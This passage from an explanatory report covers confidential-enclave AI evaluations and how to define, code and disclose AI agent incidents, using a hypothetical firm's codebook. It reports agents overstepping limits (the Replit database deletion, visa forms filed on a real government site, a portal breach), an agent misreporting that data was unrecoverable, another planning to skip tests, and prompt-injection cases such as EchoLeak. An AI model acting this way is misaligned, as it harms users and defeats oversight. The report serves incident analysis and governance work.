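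Google DeepMind announced the first such test of a commercial AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators could not see the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) and Google could not see the prompts. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used reserve prompts that no model had ever processed, from the AILuminate safety benchmark. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content.

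*Double Blind Evals*, by Trask and colleagues, describes the procedure. One party rents the enclave and can switch it off but has no other privilege. Each side checks the signed list of software and uploads its secret material with the code to run it. Each then reviews the other's code. Parts of the code may stay hidden if software can confirm that they call only approved functions that can't send data out. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to the party they agreed on.

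The technical report gives no scores. Its main findings are about the testing arrangement, and most of its authors work for Google or OpenMined, which built that arrangement. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than computing. Some of Google's code for running Gemini was proprietary and would have been too much work to replace, so AVERI knowingly accepted that the parties could not inspect or check everything.

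Enclave security also assumes that the cloud company and the chip maker won't collude against the user. In this pilot, Google was the cloud company, owned the model, and ran the service that verified the signed list. The evaluators therefore had to trust Google more than the design intends. CENSUS, a security company, tested the same type of Google machine and found that the basic protections worked but some weaknesses needed fixing.

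Costs depend heavily on the hardware. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, ran a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks:

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor with an enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor without an enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
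| Graphics processor without an enclave | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

Testing in the enclave cost 48 times as much as testing on a graphics processor, mostly because Amazon's enclaves could not use graphics processors and the model had to run on an ordinary one. The enclave itself only doubled the cost. Accuracy fell mainly because the researchers had to compress the model to fit it into memory. In return, the system published a signed record that ties the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the data, so a customer could later check that the model they were using was the one tested.

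Newer graphics chips have built-in enclaves, which remove most of this overhead. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) reports that an enclave on Nvidia's H100 chip added just under 1% to response times for a larger model with long inputs. Trask and colleagues put the overhead below 5%, a figure they took from a 2023 Nvidia article and did not measure themselves. The overhead is higher for tests that examine a model's internals. Tinfoil (2026), which sells enclave hosting, reports that the think tank Pour Demain measured it at 33–38%.

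### Why agents are harder to test this way

NIST's image tests produce one short answer per item, and Google's pilot produces one response per prompt. An agent may take hundreds of steps, many of which involve systems outside the test.

Live tools are the hardest part to accommodate. An enclave protects the evaluator's tasks only if nothing inside it can send messages out, and an agent with a web browser sends them constantly. If the agent searches for an error message from a hidden task, the search company receives part of that task. Evaluators can put copies of websites and other services inside the enclave, but someone has to build and inspect each copy, and an agent may behave differently with copies than with the originals.

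Overhead adds up over a long run. At the speed Schnabl and colleagues measured in their enclave, an agent would get through about 6,600 tokens in the 60 minutes that the invented firm allows, compared with about 727,000 on their graphics processor. The H100 would remove most of that gap for models that fit on one chip, but the biggest models need large clusters, which Trask and colleagues list as future work.

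Quiz results can be summarised in one number without revealing the questions, but an agent's transcript contains the task, excerpts from the files and often the system prompt. Sharing it therefore reveals the test to the developer or the developer's trade secrets to the evaluator. Somebody still has to read it, or faults in the test, like the misnamed file in the joint government exercise, will be mistaken for failures of the agent. The least bad solution is probably for a reviewer whom both sides accept to read a random sample of transcripts and report only the types of fault.

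Many agents, including the invented firm's, use a model hosted by another company, so every task passes through that company's servers. To seal the test completely, the firm would have to persuade the model's developer to put the model's weights in an enclave as well.

### What the invented firm should choose

The firm should support its test results with an attestation backed by hashes. NIST's programme doesn't test agents yet, and an enclave would depend on a model developer that has little reason to help a small customer. The firm registers 100 hashes, one for each final task, before the test begins. Its three largest customers choose the reviewer, because they lose the most if the review is lenient, and the firm pays the reviewer's full fee in advance.

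The reviewer reads every task, regrades 100 of the 500 runs and watches the agent attempt ten tasks again. The repeat attempts make it harder for the firm to hide that it tested a special version of the agent. The contract lets the reviewer publish any finding. The firm may remove only customers' data, task text and details of unfixed security flaws, and the reviewer states how much the firm removed.

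The monthly deletion count needs a different method, because the reviewer can't read customers' transcripts. The reviewer's program should instead run on the firm's server, across all 200,000 session records, and return three numbers: total sessions, sessions in which the agent deleted anything, and sessions that staff labelled as unrequested deletions. If the second number is 9,000 and the third is 10, the reviewer can ask how staff ruled out the other 8,990. The firm would need an enclave only if a buyer insisted on testing the agent with tasks that neither the firm nor the model's developer may ever see.

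## Defining incident categories that others can apply

When the reviewer asks how the hypothetical firm's staff ruled out 8,990 of 9,000 deletions, they need a written rule to cite. An outsider who applies that rule to the same sessions should get nearly the same answer.

Companies have few shared rules of this kind for agents. TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era* reports that Craig Porter, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, lists the lack of a shared definition of an AI incident among the problems Gartner sees most often. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* cites a survey in which 65% of enterprises reported at least one incident involving an agent. The invented firm can't compare itself with that figure unless it knows what the respondents counted as an incident.

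### What counts as one event

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave agents a cybersecurity challenge and left internet access on. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, reports that agents acted against real online projects and people in 10 of 122 runs, taking 19 such actions in total. The test could therefore count as one incident, 10 or 19, depending on whether the unit is the whole test, the run or the action.

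*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a similar case at Anthropic. A model under test was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. This could be recorded as one event or 20, depending on whether causes or submissions are counted.

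Totals from different counters can differ widely for this reason. Four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents under training or evaluation between July and October 2026, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. The article's writer, an executive at the security company Mitiga, estimates that the number is probably over 80 but gives no counting rule. The higher figure could include events that the companies left out, or it could count as several events what the companies counted as one.

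The invented firm should count sessions because its denominator is sessions. If the agent deletes three files in one session, staff record one event and enter "3" in a separate field. If the same fault affects several sessions, staff record each session as a separate event and link them with a shared reference number.

Each event also needs two dates: when it occurred and when the firm discovered it. Anthropic found out in late September about a false tip that one of its models had sent to the Philadelphia police in July. A firm that counts by date of discovery would include such an event in September's total, while one that counts by date of occurrence would include it in July's and have to correct a figure it had already published. Counting by occurrence shows more accurately when the agent misbehaved, as long as the firm marks recent months as provisional.

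### Incidents, near misses, hazards and vulnerabilities

*Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition* surveyed how AI and other fields use terms such as "incident" and "hazard", in preparation for the definitions the OECD published in 2024. Under those definitions, an AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to human rights and other legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident.

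In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. Its test for an incident is instead whether an agent broke the limits its operator had set, so an event can be an incident without harming anyone. A near miss only creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

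A vulnerability is a weakness that exists whether or not anything happens, such as an access token that allows too much. These four invented cases show how the terms divide. They assume that nobody told the agent to delete anything and that deleting a backup is a significant act:

| What happened | OECD | NIST, NSA and CISA | Invented firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's token allowed it to delete backups, but it never tried | Hazard | Neither, because nothing occurred | Vulnerability |
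| The agent tried to delete a backup and a permission check stopped it | Hazard | Near miss | Near miss |
| The agent deleted a backup, and staff restored it before anyone needed it | Hazard | Control incident | Incident without harm |
| The agent deleted a backup, and a customer lost a day's bookings | Incident | Control incident | Incident with harm |

A firm with one case of each kind would report one incident to the OECD and two to the US agencies. Even careful writers confuse the two meanings. The Eurasia Review article gives the agencies' definition but then uses the British test as its example of a near miss, because no harm followed. Under the agencies' definition, the test looks more like an incident, since agents had already left the exercise and acted on outsiders.

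Near misses are worth recording because they are more common than accidents and, as Hoefer argues, can show what repeatedly comes close to failing. They are also easy to overlook. A blocked deletion leaves every file in place, so staff will find it only if the scaffold logs the commands it refuses. A firm that improves its logging will report more near misses even if its agent hasn't changed, so the invented firm should publish near misses separately and never add them to its incident count.

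### Why causes and harms need separate fields

Many lists of incident types mix causes with harms. A slide from In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, lists data drift, user error and discrimination as types of unintentional incident. Data drift means that the data a model receives has changed since its training. If drift leads a hiring model to reject qualified women, the event belongs under both "data drift" and "discrimination".

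Suppose the invented firm's staff trace 6 of the month's 10 deletions to misread instructions and 4 to faulty tools, and 5 of the 10 permanently destroyed data. A single list with the headings "misread instruction", "faulty tool" and "permanent data loss" would show 6, 4 and 5, a total of 15 for only 10 deletions. Requiring one heading per event would bring the total down to 10, but the count for permanent data loss could then be anything from 0 to 5, depending on whether staff file by cause or by harm.

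If staff record the cause and the harm of 10 incidents in separate fields, the counts in each field add up to 10. They can also combine the fields and might find that 4 of the 6 misread instructions destroyed data but only 1 of the 4 tool faults did, which a single list can't show.

Who acted needs its own field too. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, points out that AI can be the target of an attack, or a deceiver working for either the attacker or the defender. A heading such as "AI-related" would lump all of these together. The invented firm's codebook could use seven fields:

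| Field | Values | Rule for a hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Agent, user, staff, outsider, unknown | If planted text steered the agent, enter "agent" here and record the text as the trigger |
| Trigger | Misread instruction, planted instruction, tool fault, none found, not yet known | Staff may replace "not yet known" later, and they record the date of the change |
| Limit crossed | User's instruction, firm's rule, technical permission, approval step, none | Enter all that apply |
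| Action | Blocked, completed | A partial deletion counts as completed |
| Harm | None, temporary, lasting, unknown | Harm is temporary if anyone had to work without the data, however briefly |
| Severity | 0 to 3 | Set by hours of work lost and number of people affected |
| How found | Automatic monitor, staff review, user, outside party | Enter whoever noticed first |

Severity measures what actually happened, so that staff don't rank a blocked attempt on a whole database above the real loss of a customer's file. "How found" helps readers interpret a rise in the total number of events. If the extra events all came from a monitor that the firm installed that month, the agent probably hasn't become worse.

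The Eurasia Review article proposes a similar record for sharing between countries, adding the agent's original assignment, its tools, the evidence for the classification, and the conditions under which work resumed. The record would also separate observed behaviour from researchers' guesses about the agent's intentions. The invented firm's fields need the same separation. Staff can read in a log that the agent ran a deletion command, but "misread instruction" is an inference, so the codebook should state what evidence supports it.

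Recording facts instead of a single label also lets others apply their own definitions. Roughly, an event counts as an OECD incident if the harm field is "temporary" or "lasting". It counts as a control incident if the agent completed a significant action, crossed a limit and had no planted instruction. The firm can publish one set of records and let readers count incidents under either definition.

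### Three lists with three purposes

The OECD wants governments to be able to track AI harms across countries, and its monitor relies on news reports. A definition based on harm suits that purpose because journalists usually write about consequences. It works less well for a firm's internal records, since most of the events staff want to learn from cause no harm.

OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025 to help developers decide what to defend against. The ten risks are:

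1. Agent goal hijack
2. Tool misuse and exploitation
3. Identity and privilege abuse
4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities
5. Unexpected code execution
6. Memory and context poisoning
7. Insecure communication between agents
8. Cascading failures
9. Exploitation of people's trust in agents
10. Rogue agents

The entries overlap. An attacker who plants text in an agent's memory (6) may do so to hijack its goal (1) and make it misuse a tool (2). This isn't a problem in a checklist, because guarding against the same attack twice wastes little effort, but the attack would appear three times in a table of counts. The list also doesn't record how much harm an attack did, so a blocked attack and a disastrous one get the same label.

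VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing, is the closest model for what the invented firm needs. Verizon, the US telecoms company, developed it so that organisations could describe security breaches in common terms while keeping their case files private. An analyst reads the private file and codes four main things: the actor (external, internal or partner), the action (such as hacking, malware, misuse or error), the asset affected, and the attribute compromised (confidentiality, integrity or availability). Other fields cover how the victim discovered the breach and what it cost. The organisation has to share only the coded record. Verizon pools such records from many contributors in its annual report on data breaches.

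VERIS lets analysts record several actions for one incident, since a data thief may trick an employee and then install malware. Counts can therefore overlap, but only within a field, and analysts can still report the share of incidents that involved each action. CISA's online incident form, revised in November 2026, similarly asks whether an incident involved malware, hacking, an insider or attempts to trick people. It borrows terms from a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Common terms help CISA notice when attacks on different organisations may be linked, according to Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026).

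The weak point of VERIS for agents is how it classifies actors. Its designers had people and organisations in mind, and an agent that deletes a database on its own initiative doesn't fit comfortably as an outsider, insider or partner. Analysts could broaden one of these categories to include agents, but they might not all choose the same one.

### The US practices of October 2026

The document from NIST, the NSA and CISA is voluntary and dates from 16 October 2026. Its title uses "super intelligence" because a recent executive order tells federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

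Ten practices cover five stages. To prepare, an organisation limits each agent's access to what its task requires, tells the agent where the task ends, and builds ways to stop it quickly. It also sets criteria and severity scores for incidents, and opens a channel for affected outsiders to report them. The agencies advise organisations to assume, when designing controls, that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses.

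The National Law Review summarises the later stages. To detect incidents, the organisation defines each agent's boundary and watches the model, the scaffold, the machine and the network with monitors the agent can't reach. It also plants "canaries", decoys that reveal when an agent has gone where it shouldn't. To respond, it shuts down the run, pauses similar agents and revokes the credentials the agent used. Before restarting, it checks that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. It then tells affected parties, the government and, where appropriate, the public.

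Two of the practices apply directly to incident records. Organisations should keep records of the actions and tool calls that their systems rejected, because they can't count near misses without them. People should also verify key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them, so that the classification doesn't depend only on the agent's own account.

The central term, **control incident**, means that one or more agents took significant uninstructed actions that compromised the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These may be explicit or implicit, and are meant to limit the task or keep people in charge. The agencies contrast a control incident, where the AI is the source, with a cybersecurity incident, where a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server. An agent that makes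 an unauthorised payment may cause a control incident without any break-in.

**Uninstructed** means neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take the action. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them, the agencies treat the result as instructed, so it falls outside the definition, at least as the primary cause. The same applies to a model with a deliberately planted backdoor.

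Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026) reports that a July 2025 update to Amazon Q, a coding assistant, contained a prompt telling the agent to delete files, shut down servers and remove cloud data. An agent that carried out that prompt would have done much the same damage as the agent at PocketOS. The PocketOS deletion would count as a control incident if nothing had told the agent to delete the database, but the Amazon Q case would not, because the prompt called for the damage.

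It makes sense to keep the two apart because they need different fixes. Filtering hostile text would not have helped PocketOS, and an agent that never oversteps on its own could still obey a planted command. Hoefer makes a similar point about jailbreaks, which can produce the same headlines as an agent that crosses a boundary unprompted. But the rule is hard to apply early on. In Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, a specialist at BeyondTrust, which sells identity security, objects that the agent's intent is often unknown when an event occurs, and that investigators have only an identity, its permissions and a log of actions. The invented firm handles this with its "not yet known" value, which lets staff report the deletion at once and classify the trigger after they have read the transcript.

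The definition leaves other decisions to whoever applies it. It sets no threshold for how large a "significant" action must be, and the agencies list severity scores among the areas for future work. They also don't define the operator. This matters little in a laboratory, where the same people run the agent and give it tasks, but often one company runs a deployed agent and another instructs it. Suppose a customer, in good faith, asks the invented firm's agent to delete a shared folder, which the firm's rules forbid. If the firm is the operator, neither the operator nor an adversary directed the deletion, so a literal reader would call it uninstructed, though most people would not. The firm's codebook should therefore count a legitimate user's request as an instruction and record the broken rule under "limit crossed".

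### Objections from outside the laboratories

The TechRadar article argues that the document neglects the organisations that agents harm. Its writer estimates that about half of the 30 or so disclosed events reached an outside party, and that none of those parties was training or evaluating an agent at the time. The writer also objects that the document excludes injected instructions, and that the monitoring practice covers the model, scaffold, machine and network but omits identity, meaning the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. Mitiga has a commercial interest in this market, but the deletion at PocketOS, which depended on a token, supports the point about identity.

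The agencies don't appear to have replied, but the document addresses part of the criticism. Its definition covers incidents during an agent's use as well as its training, whether or not they affect outsiders. The agencies also ask organisations to notify parties whose systems an agent compromised, including those that were not the final target, and say the practices "may also apply to deployers". However, the document gives no advice to outside victims themselves. According to The Vanguard USA, CISA describes the guidance as aimed particularly at unreleased systems with reduced safeguards, so the narrow audience seems deliberate.

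TechRadar's writer expects NIST to cover agentic systems in future phases of its guidance, but ExecutiveGov says those phases may address training and evaluating such systems, which wouldn't help a company that only uses one. NIST's separate plan to update its general guidance on responding to security incidents looks more promising for deployers. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering two parts. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in the workshop behind the plan also discussed consistent terms for classifying incidents and common formats for reporting them.

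### One deletion under each scheme

The database deletion at Replit in July 2025 is a useful test because its facts are public and the schemes classify it differently. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By his account, which Fortune reported, he had told the agent to make no changes without permission. It deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then told him that the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and recovered it.

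| Scheme | Classification | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Incident or hazard | Whether a temporary loss of data is harm to property |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Control incident | The agent broke an explicit limit, and nobody had told it to delete the data |
| OWASP | Tool misuse, privilege abuse, rogue agent, or all of them | Which weakness the coder considers most important |
| VERIS | A loss of availability affecting a database, through error or misuse by an actor who is hard to place | Whether the coder treats the agent as the customer's tool or as part of Replit's service |
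| Invented firm | Completed action by the agent; no trigger found; user's instruction crossed; temporary harm; found by the user | The seven fields, with severity depending on the hours lost |

The schemes' classifications depend on different facts. If the data had been lost for good, the event would clearly be an "incident" under the OECD's definition, while the US agencies' classification wouldn't change. If an attacker had planted the command, the harm to Lemkin would have been the same, but the event would no longer be a control incident, OWASP's first category would fit best, and there would be an obvious external actor to record in VERIS.

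The agent's false statement about recovery is also hard to classify. An OWASP coder might add the category for exploiting people's trust, which would give one deletion four labels. The invented firm's staff would treat the statement as part of the same event because their unit is the session, and their codebook could add a yes-or-no field for misleading statements. The episode also gives a practical reason not to classify events from an agent's own explanation, since anyone who had relied on it here would have recorded lasting harm.

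### Measuring whether two people agree

A codebook can look clear to its writers and still produce different answers from different readers. To find out, two coders classify the same events separately. Suppose two members of the invented firm's staff sort 100 events into incidents and near misses:

| | Coder B: incident | Coder B: near miss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: incident | 20 | 10 | 30 |
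| Coder A: near miss | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 85 events, so their raw agreement is 85%. Some of that would happen even if they ignored the events and handed out labels at random in the same proportions. Both would say "incident" 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% of the time and "near miss" 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5% of the time, which makes 60% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the coders covered:

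κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 0.625

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Landis and Koch proposed a widely used scale in 1977 that labels values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but they admitted that their cut-offs were arbitrary. With only 100 events, the 95% interval runs from about 0.45 to 0.80, so the firm can't be sure its codebook reaches even 0.61.

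For the same agent, Coder A would publish 30 incidents, a fifth more than Coder B's 25. They agreed on only 20 of the 35 events that at least one of them called an incident. Coder A may be stricter, but if both were equally strict, their 15 disagreements would still split 10 to 5 or more unevenly by chance about 30% of the time.

Kappa falls when one category is rare. If both coders had said "incident" for 2 events and "near miss" for 83, with the same 15 disagreements, raw agreement would still be 85% but kappa would be only about 0.13. The low kappa would reflect how rarely the coders agreed on which events were incidents. Readers therefore can't compare kappas from two firms whose incidents are not equally common. The firm should publish the four counts in the table, which don't identify any customer and let readers calculate whichever measure they prefer.

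### Revising the codebook

To find out what the firm should fix, the two coders go through the 15 disagreements together and look for the unclear or missing rule behind each one. Suppose that 9 involve files that the agent deleted and the user restored within minutes. Coder A labeled all 9 as incidents, and Coder B labeled them as near misses. Another 4 involve commands that a permission check stopped halfway, and the last 2 are a coder's careless mistakes, which need no new rule. The codebook needs a rule for restored files and one for partial actions, each with an example that counts as an incident and one that doesn't.

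If the new rule classifies the 9 restored files as near misses and the coders apply it perfectly, agreement on these 100 events rises to 94% and kappa to 0.83. These figures overstate the codebook's reliability, just as tuning an agent on test tasks inflates its score, so the firm has to test the revised version on new events, with the coders working separately again.

At least one coder in the new test should have had no part in writing the rules. Colleagues who have discussed hundreds of cases together may agree because of shared habits that the written rules don't cover, while an outsider has to rely on the rules alone. Since outside coders can't read customers' transcripts, the firm can give them invented cases and public ones such as the Replit and PocketOS incidents. Invented cases tend to be tidier than real ones, so agreement on them will probably be higher.

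After each test, the firm publishes the codebook with a version number, the counts from the test and a list of what changed. It should also watch the share of events that staff mark "unknown" or can't fit under any heading. When that share grows, the agent is probably doing things that the codebook wasn't written to cover.

### Changing a category without breaking the series

Improving a definition makes new counts harder to compare with old ones. Suppose version 1 of the codebook counts every unrequested deletion, and version 2 leaves out deletions that the user reversed within an hour. If the switch alone lowers the firm's monthly count from 10 to 7, a chart would show a 30% improvement even though the agent's behavior hadn't changed.

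The surest way to keep counts comparable after a category's definition changes is to recode every old event under version 2 of the codebook and republish the whole series. This works only if the records are more detailed than the categories. Staff should record "restored after 40 minutes", for example, and use the codebook to classify the event as "temporary". A firm that stored only the label would have to go back to the transcripts, which it may have deleted by then.

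If recoding isn't possible, the firm can apply both versions during an overlap period. If it finds 31 events under version 1 and 22 under version 2 in three months, readers can estimate that version 2 captures about 71% of what version 1 did. With so few events, the true share could be from about 53% to 84%. A longer overlap would narrow that range.

New categories cause the least disruption when they divide an old one. The firm could split "planted instruction" into text from web pages and text from emails, and the two would still add up to the old total. Merging categories also works if staff keep the finer codes in their own records. A category whose meaning changes should get a new name, because someone who downloads five years of data will otherwise add together counts of different things. The firm has promised to withdraw a version at 10 deletions per 100,000 sessions. If it redefines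 "deletion", it should restate that limit in the same release, because a narrower definition would otherwise allow more deletions before a withdrawal without the firm saying so.

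## Reporting an incident without releasing its logs

The seven fields in the invented firm's codebook record that an agent deleted a file, which limit it crossed and whether anyone had to work without the data, but little about why the deletion happened. To find the cause, somebody has to read the session's logs, which contain the customer's data. The firm therefore has to decide which evidence to keep, what to show an investigator in confidence and what to tell everyone else.

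### What an investigator needs

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, start from the possible causes of an incident and work out what evidence would confirm each one or rule it out. They borrow the approach from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace a chain of causes from an organisation's practices down to one person's mistake. For agents, they propose three kinds of cause:

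- **System factors** come from how developers built the agent, including its training, system prompt and scaffold.
- **Contextual factors** come from the particular task, such as a vague request, an overly broad permission or a web page with planted instructions.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible breakdowns in what the agent did. It may overlook something, misinterpret it, choose a bad plan or carry out a good one badly. The term doesn't imply that the agent has a mind.

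A single incident can involve all three. Suppose a coding agent fails to fix a bug because it never reacts to an error message. The scaffold may have cut the message off before the model received it, even though the failure looks like an oversight by the model. A firm that blamed only the model would rewrite its prompt and leave the fault in the scaffold.

Different evidence helps with different causes:

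| Evidence | What it can show |
|---|---|
| System prompt and logs from each part of the scaffold | Missing instructions, or a filter that failed |
| The user's prompts and any outside text the agent read | A vague request or a planted instruction |
| The model's reasoning, outputs and actions, with timestamps | All three kinds of cause |
| System documentation and change logs | Whether a recent update introduced the problem |
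| Each tool's version, permissions, errors, and state before and after | Excessive access, or a tool that malfunctioned |
| Exact versions, settings and access to the model | Whether the incident happens again in a rerun |

Change logs matter because a combination of changes may have caused the incident. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, the company suspected the combined effect of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

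The model's written reasoning is often the most direct evidence. During one evaluation, an OpenAI agent wrote that it planned to cheat by skipping tests. But Ezell and colleagues warn that such text doesn't always match how the model reached its answer, and that penalising a model for writing about cheating can teach it to hide the intention. An investigator should therefore compare the agent's account with records the agent can't write to. A Mitiga executive, writing in TechRadar about the agencies' guidance, points out that affected organisations often hold such records in the logs of their cloud and identity systems. At PocketOS, the hosting company's logs would have recorded the deletion whatever the agent said about it.

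Reruns of an AI agent are harder to interpret than reruns of ordinary software. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in a NIST workshop noted that an AI system can behave differently under similar conditions. If an agent deletes the wrong folder in 10% of identical sessions, a single rerun has a 90% chance of not showing the problem. An investigator would need 29 reruns to bring the chance of never seeing it below 5%.

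Researchers found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, called EchoLeak. Before Microsoft fixed it, an attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal private data without the user clicking anything. From the public advisories, Ezell and colleagues could tell that Copilot's filters had failed, but not whether the model mistook the hidden text for a user's request or recognised it as hostile and complied anyway. Those two explanations call for different fixes. The example is good evidence that public reports leave out information outsiders need to diagnose a failure. It doesn't show that investigators with that information would find the right cause, because nobody in the paper had it to test this.

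### Who gets which part

Ezell and colleagues separate what belongs in an incident report from what a company should retain and show investigators on request. A report can itself be confidential, so the invented firm needs a further division between what an outside investigator reads and what the public reads:

| Evidence | The firm keeps | A confidential recipient gets | The public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
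| Transcript | The complete record | The steps that bear on the cause, with personal details removed | A short account of the order of events |
| Model and scaffold | Code and full change logs | Exact versions and recent changes | Exact versions |
| Settings | All of them | All of them | Those that reveal no secret, such as temperature |
| Tools and permissions | Every call, error and change of state | The permissions the agent had and those it used | The type of access |
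| Model's reasoning | The complete text, if available | The passage before the harmful action | A paraphrase, if it reveals nothing private |

The firm could share the evidence confidentially with the affected customer, an outside reviewer, the model's developer or a public authority. They don't all need the same material. An affected customer may read its own files but not the firm's system prompt, while the model's developer needs the prompt and can do without the customer's name. If the evidence includes an access token, the firm should revoke the token first and share only its identifier.

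Logs also have to be kept until somebody asks for them. Ezell and colleagues recommend storing complete logs for a default period, keeping them longer when an agent handles money or other risky matters, and extending the period once an investigation begins. In 2025 Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after it detected a violation of its policies. Thirty days can be too short for agents. TechRadar reports that the false tip to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, by which time a company that kept such logs for only a month would have deleted them. Some customers also have agreements under which the provider stores nothing, which may make a full investigation impossible.

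The US agencies' October practices go further for laboratories. They ask operators to preserve model weights and the test environment as far as an investigation requires, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The invented firm can't do this because another company hosts its model. It needs a contract that requires the host to keep the exact version available and hand over records after an incident. Participants in the NIST workshop asked for such clauses, along with audit rights and a duty to notify customers.

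### What companies disclose now

Manifold Security, a company that sells security for AI agents, compiled an Agent Incident Ledger of 59 publicly reported cases in which agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. The cases date from July 2025 to September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* gives the main findings as of 30 October. Only 12% of the disclosures, or about 7, gave the exact model and version, and 24% fully explained the root cause. The ledger records no published transcripts. The median time from the agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days.

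Manifold gains customers when companies worry about rogue agents, and its staff decided what counted as a "full" explanation. The figure for exact versions depends less on their judgement. It is also more troubling, because a version number is unlikely to expose any customer, and without it readers can't tell whether two incidents involved the same model.

The usual delay is probably longer than 70 days, because the ledger can't include incidents that companies have not disclosed. A case from September, for example, could appear in the ledger by 30 October only if the company disclosed it within about 60 days. The 59 cases also can't be used to calculate a rate, because they have no denominator.

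A long delay can also reflect slow detection, slow notification or both. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics in June 2026. OpenAI identified the breach in August, during a review of 50 petabytes of data, and told the government on 10 September in an email to a public mailbox, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*. The email came 84 days after the breach. Better monitoring would have shortened the time to detection, and a reporting deadline would have shortened the time between detection and notification. A report should therefore include the date the company told those affected, in addition to the codebook's two dates.

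OpenAI lets organisations that its review identifies choose whether to be named, and publishes a general account if they decline. This rule is sensible for names, but it shouldn't extend to the model version or the cause of the incident, which the affected organisation has less reason to keep secret.

### The SAFE proposal

In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a system for reporting agent incidents. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped draft the proposal. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) explains that companies now tend to investigate incidents internally, so others don't learn from them. SAFE would collect confidential reports, look for failures that recur across companies and publish advice, possibly including tests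 and detection rules that anyone could reuse.

Members would have to report an incident if an AI system:

- entered or exploited an outside party's system without authorisation;
- breached confidential information; or
- kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that the activity was unauthorised.

They would also report certain near misses. The agent's apparent intent would not affect whether an incident had to be reported. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, the draft says an agent's belief that it was in a simulation may explain an incident but doesn't remove the duty to report it. This closes a loophole, because several agents that attacked real systems in 2026 had come out of tests.

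After an incident, members would preserve nine categories of evidence, among them prompts, records of the agent's steps, tool calls, identities, permissions, credentials and human approvals. Nvidia's Justin Boitano compares the scaffold, through which all of these pass, to an aircraft's flight recorder. The deadlines come in stages:

| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies affected organisations |
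| 72 hours | Notifies customers whose data was credibly exposed |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publishes preliminary findings, where security, law and the investigation allow |
| 90 days | Reports on its progress in fixing the problem |

Staged deadlines help reconcile prompt reporting with careful analysis. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said that some governments want to hear about an incident immediately, while others want a thorough analysis first. NIST's workshop slides on the work of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warn against deadlines too short for careful analysis (*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, 2026). A first report doesn't require that analysis if it contains only the known facts and marks the cause as "not yet known".

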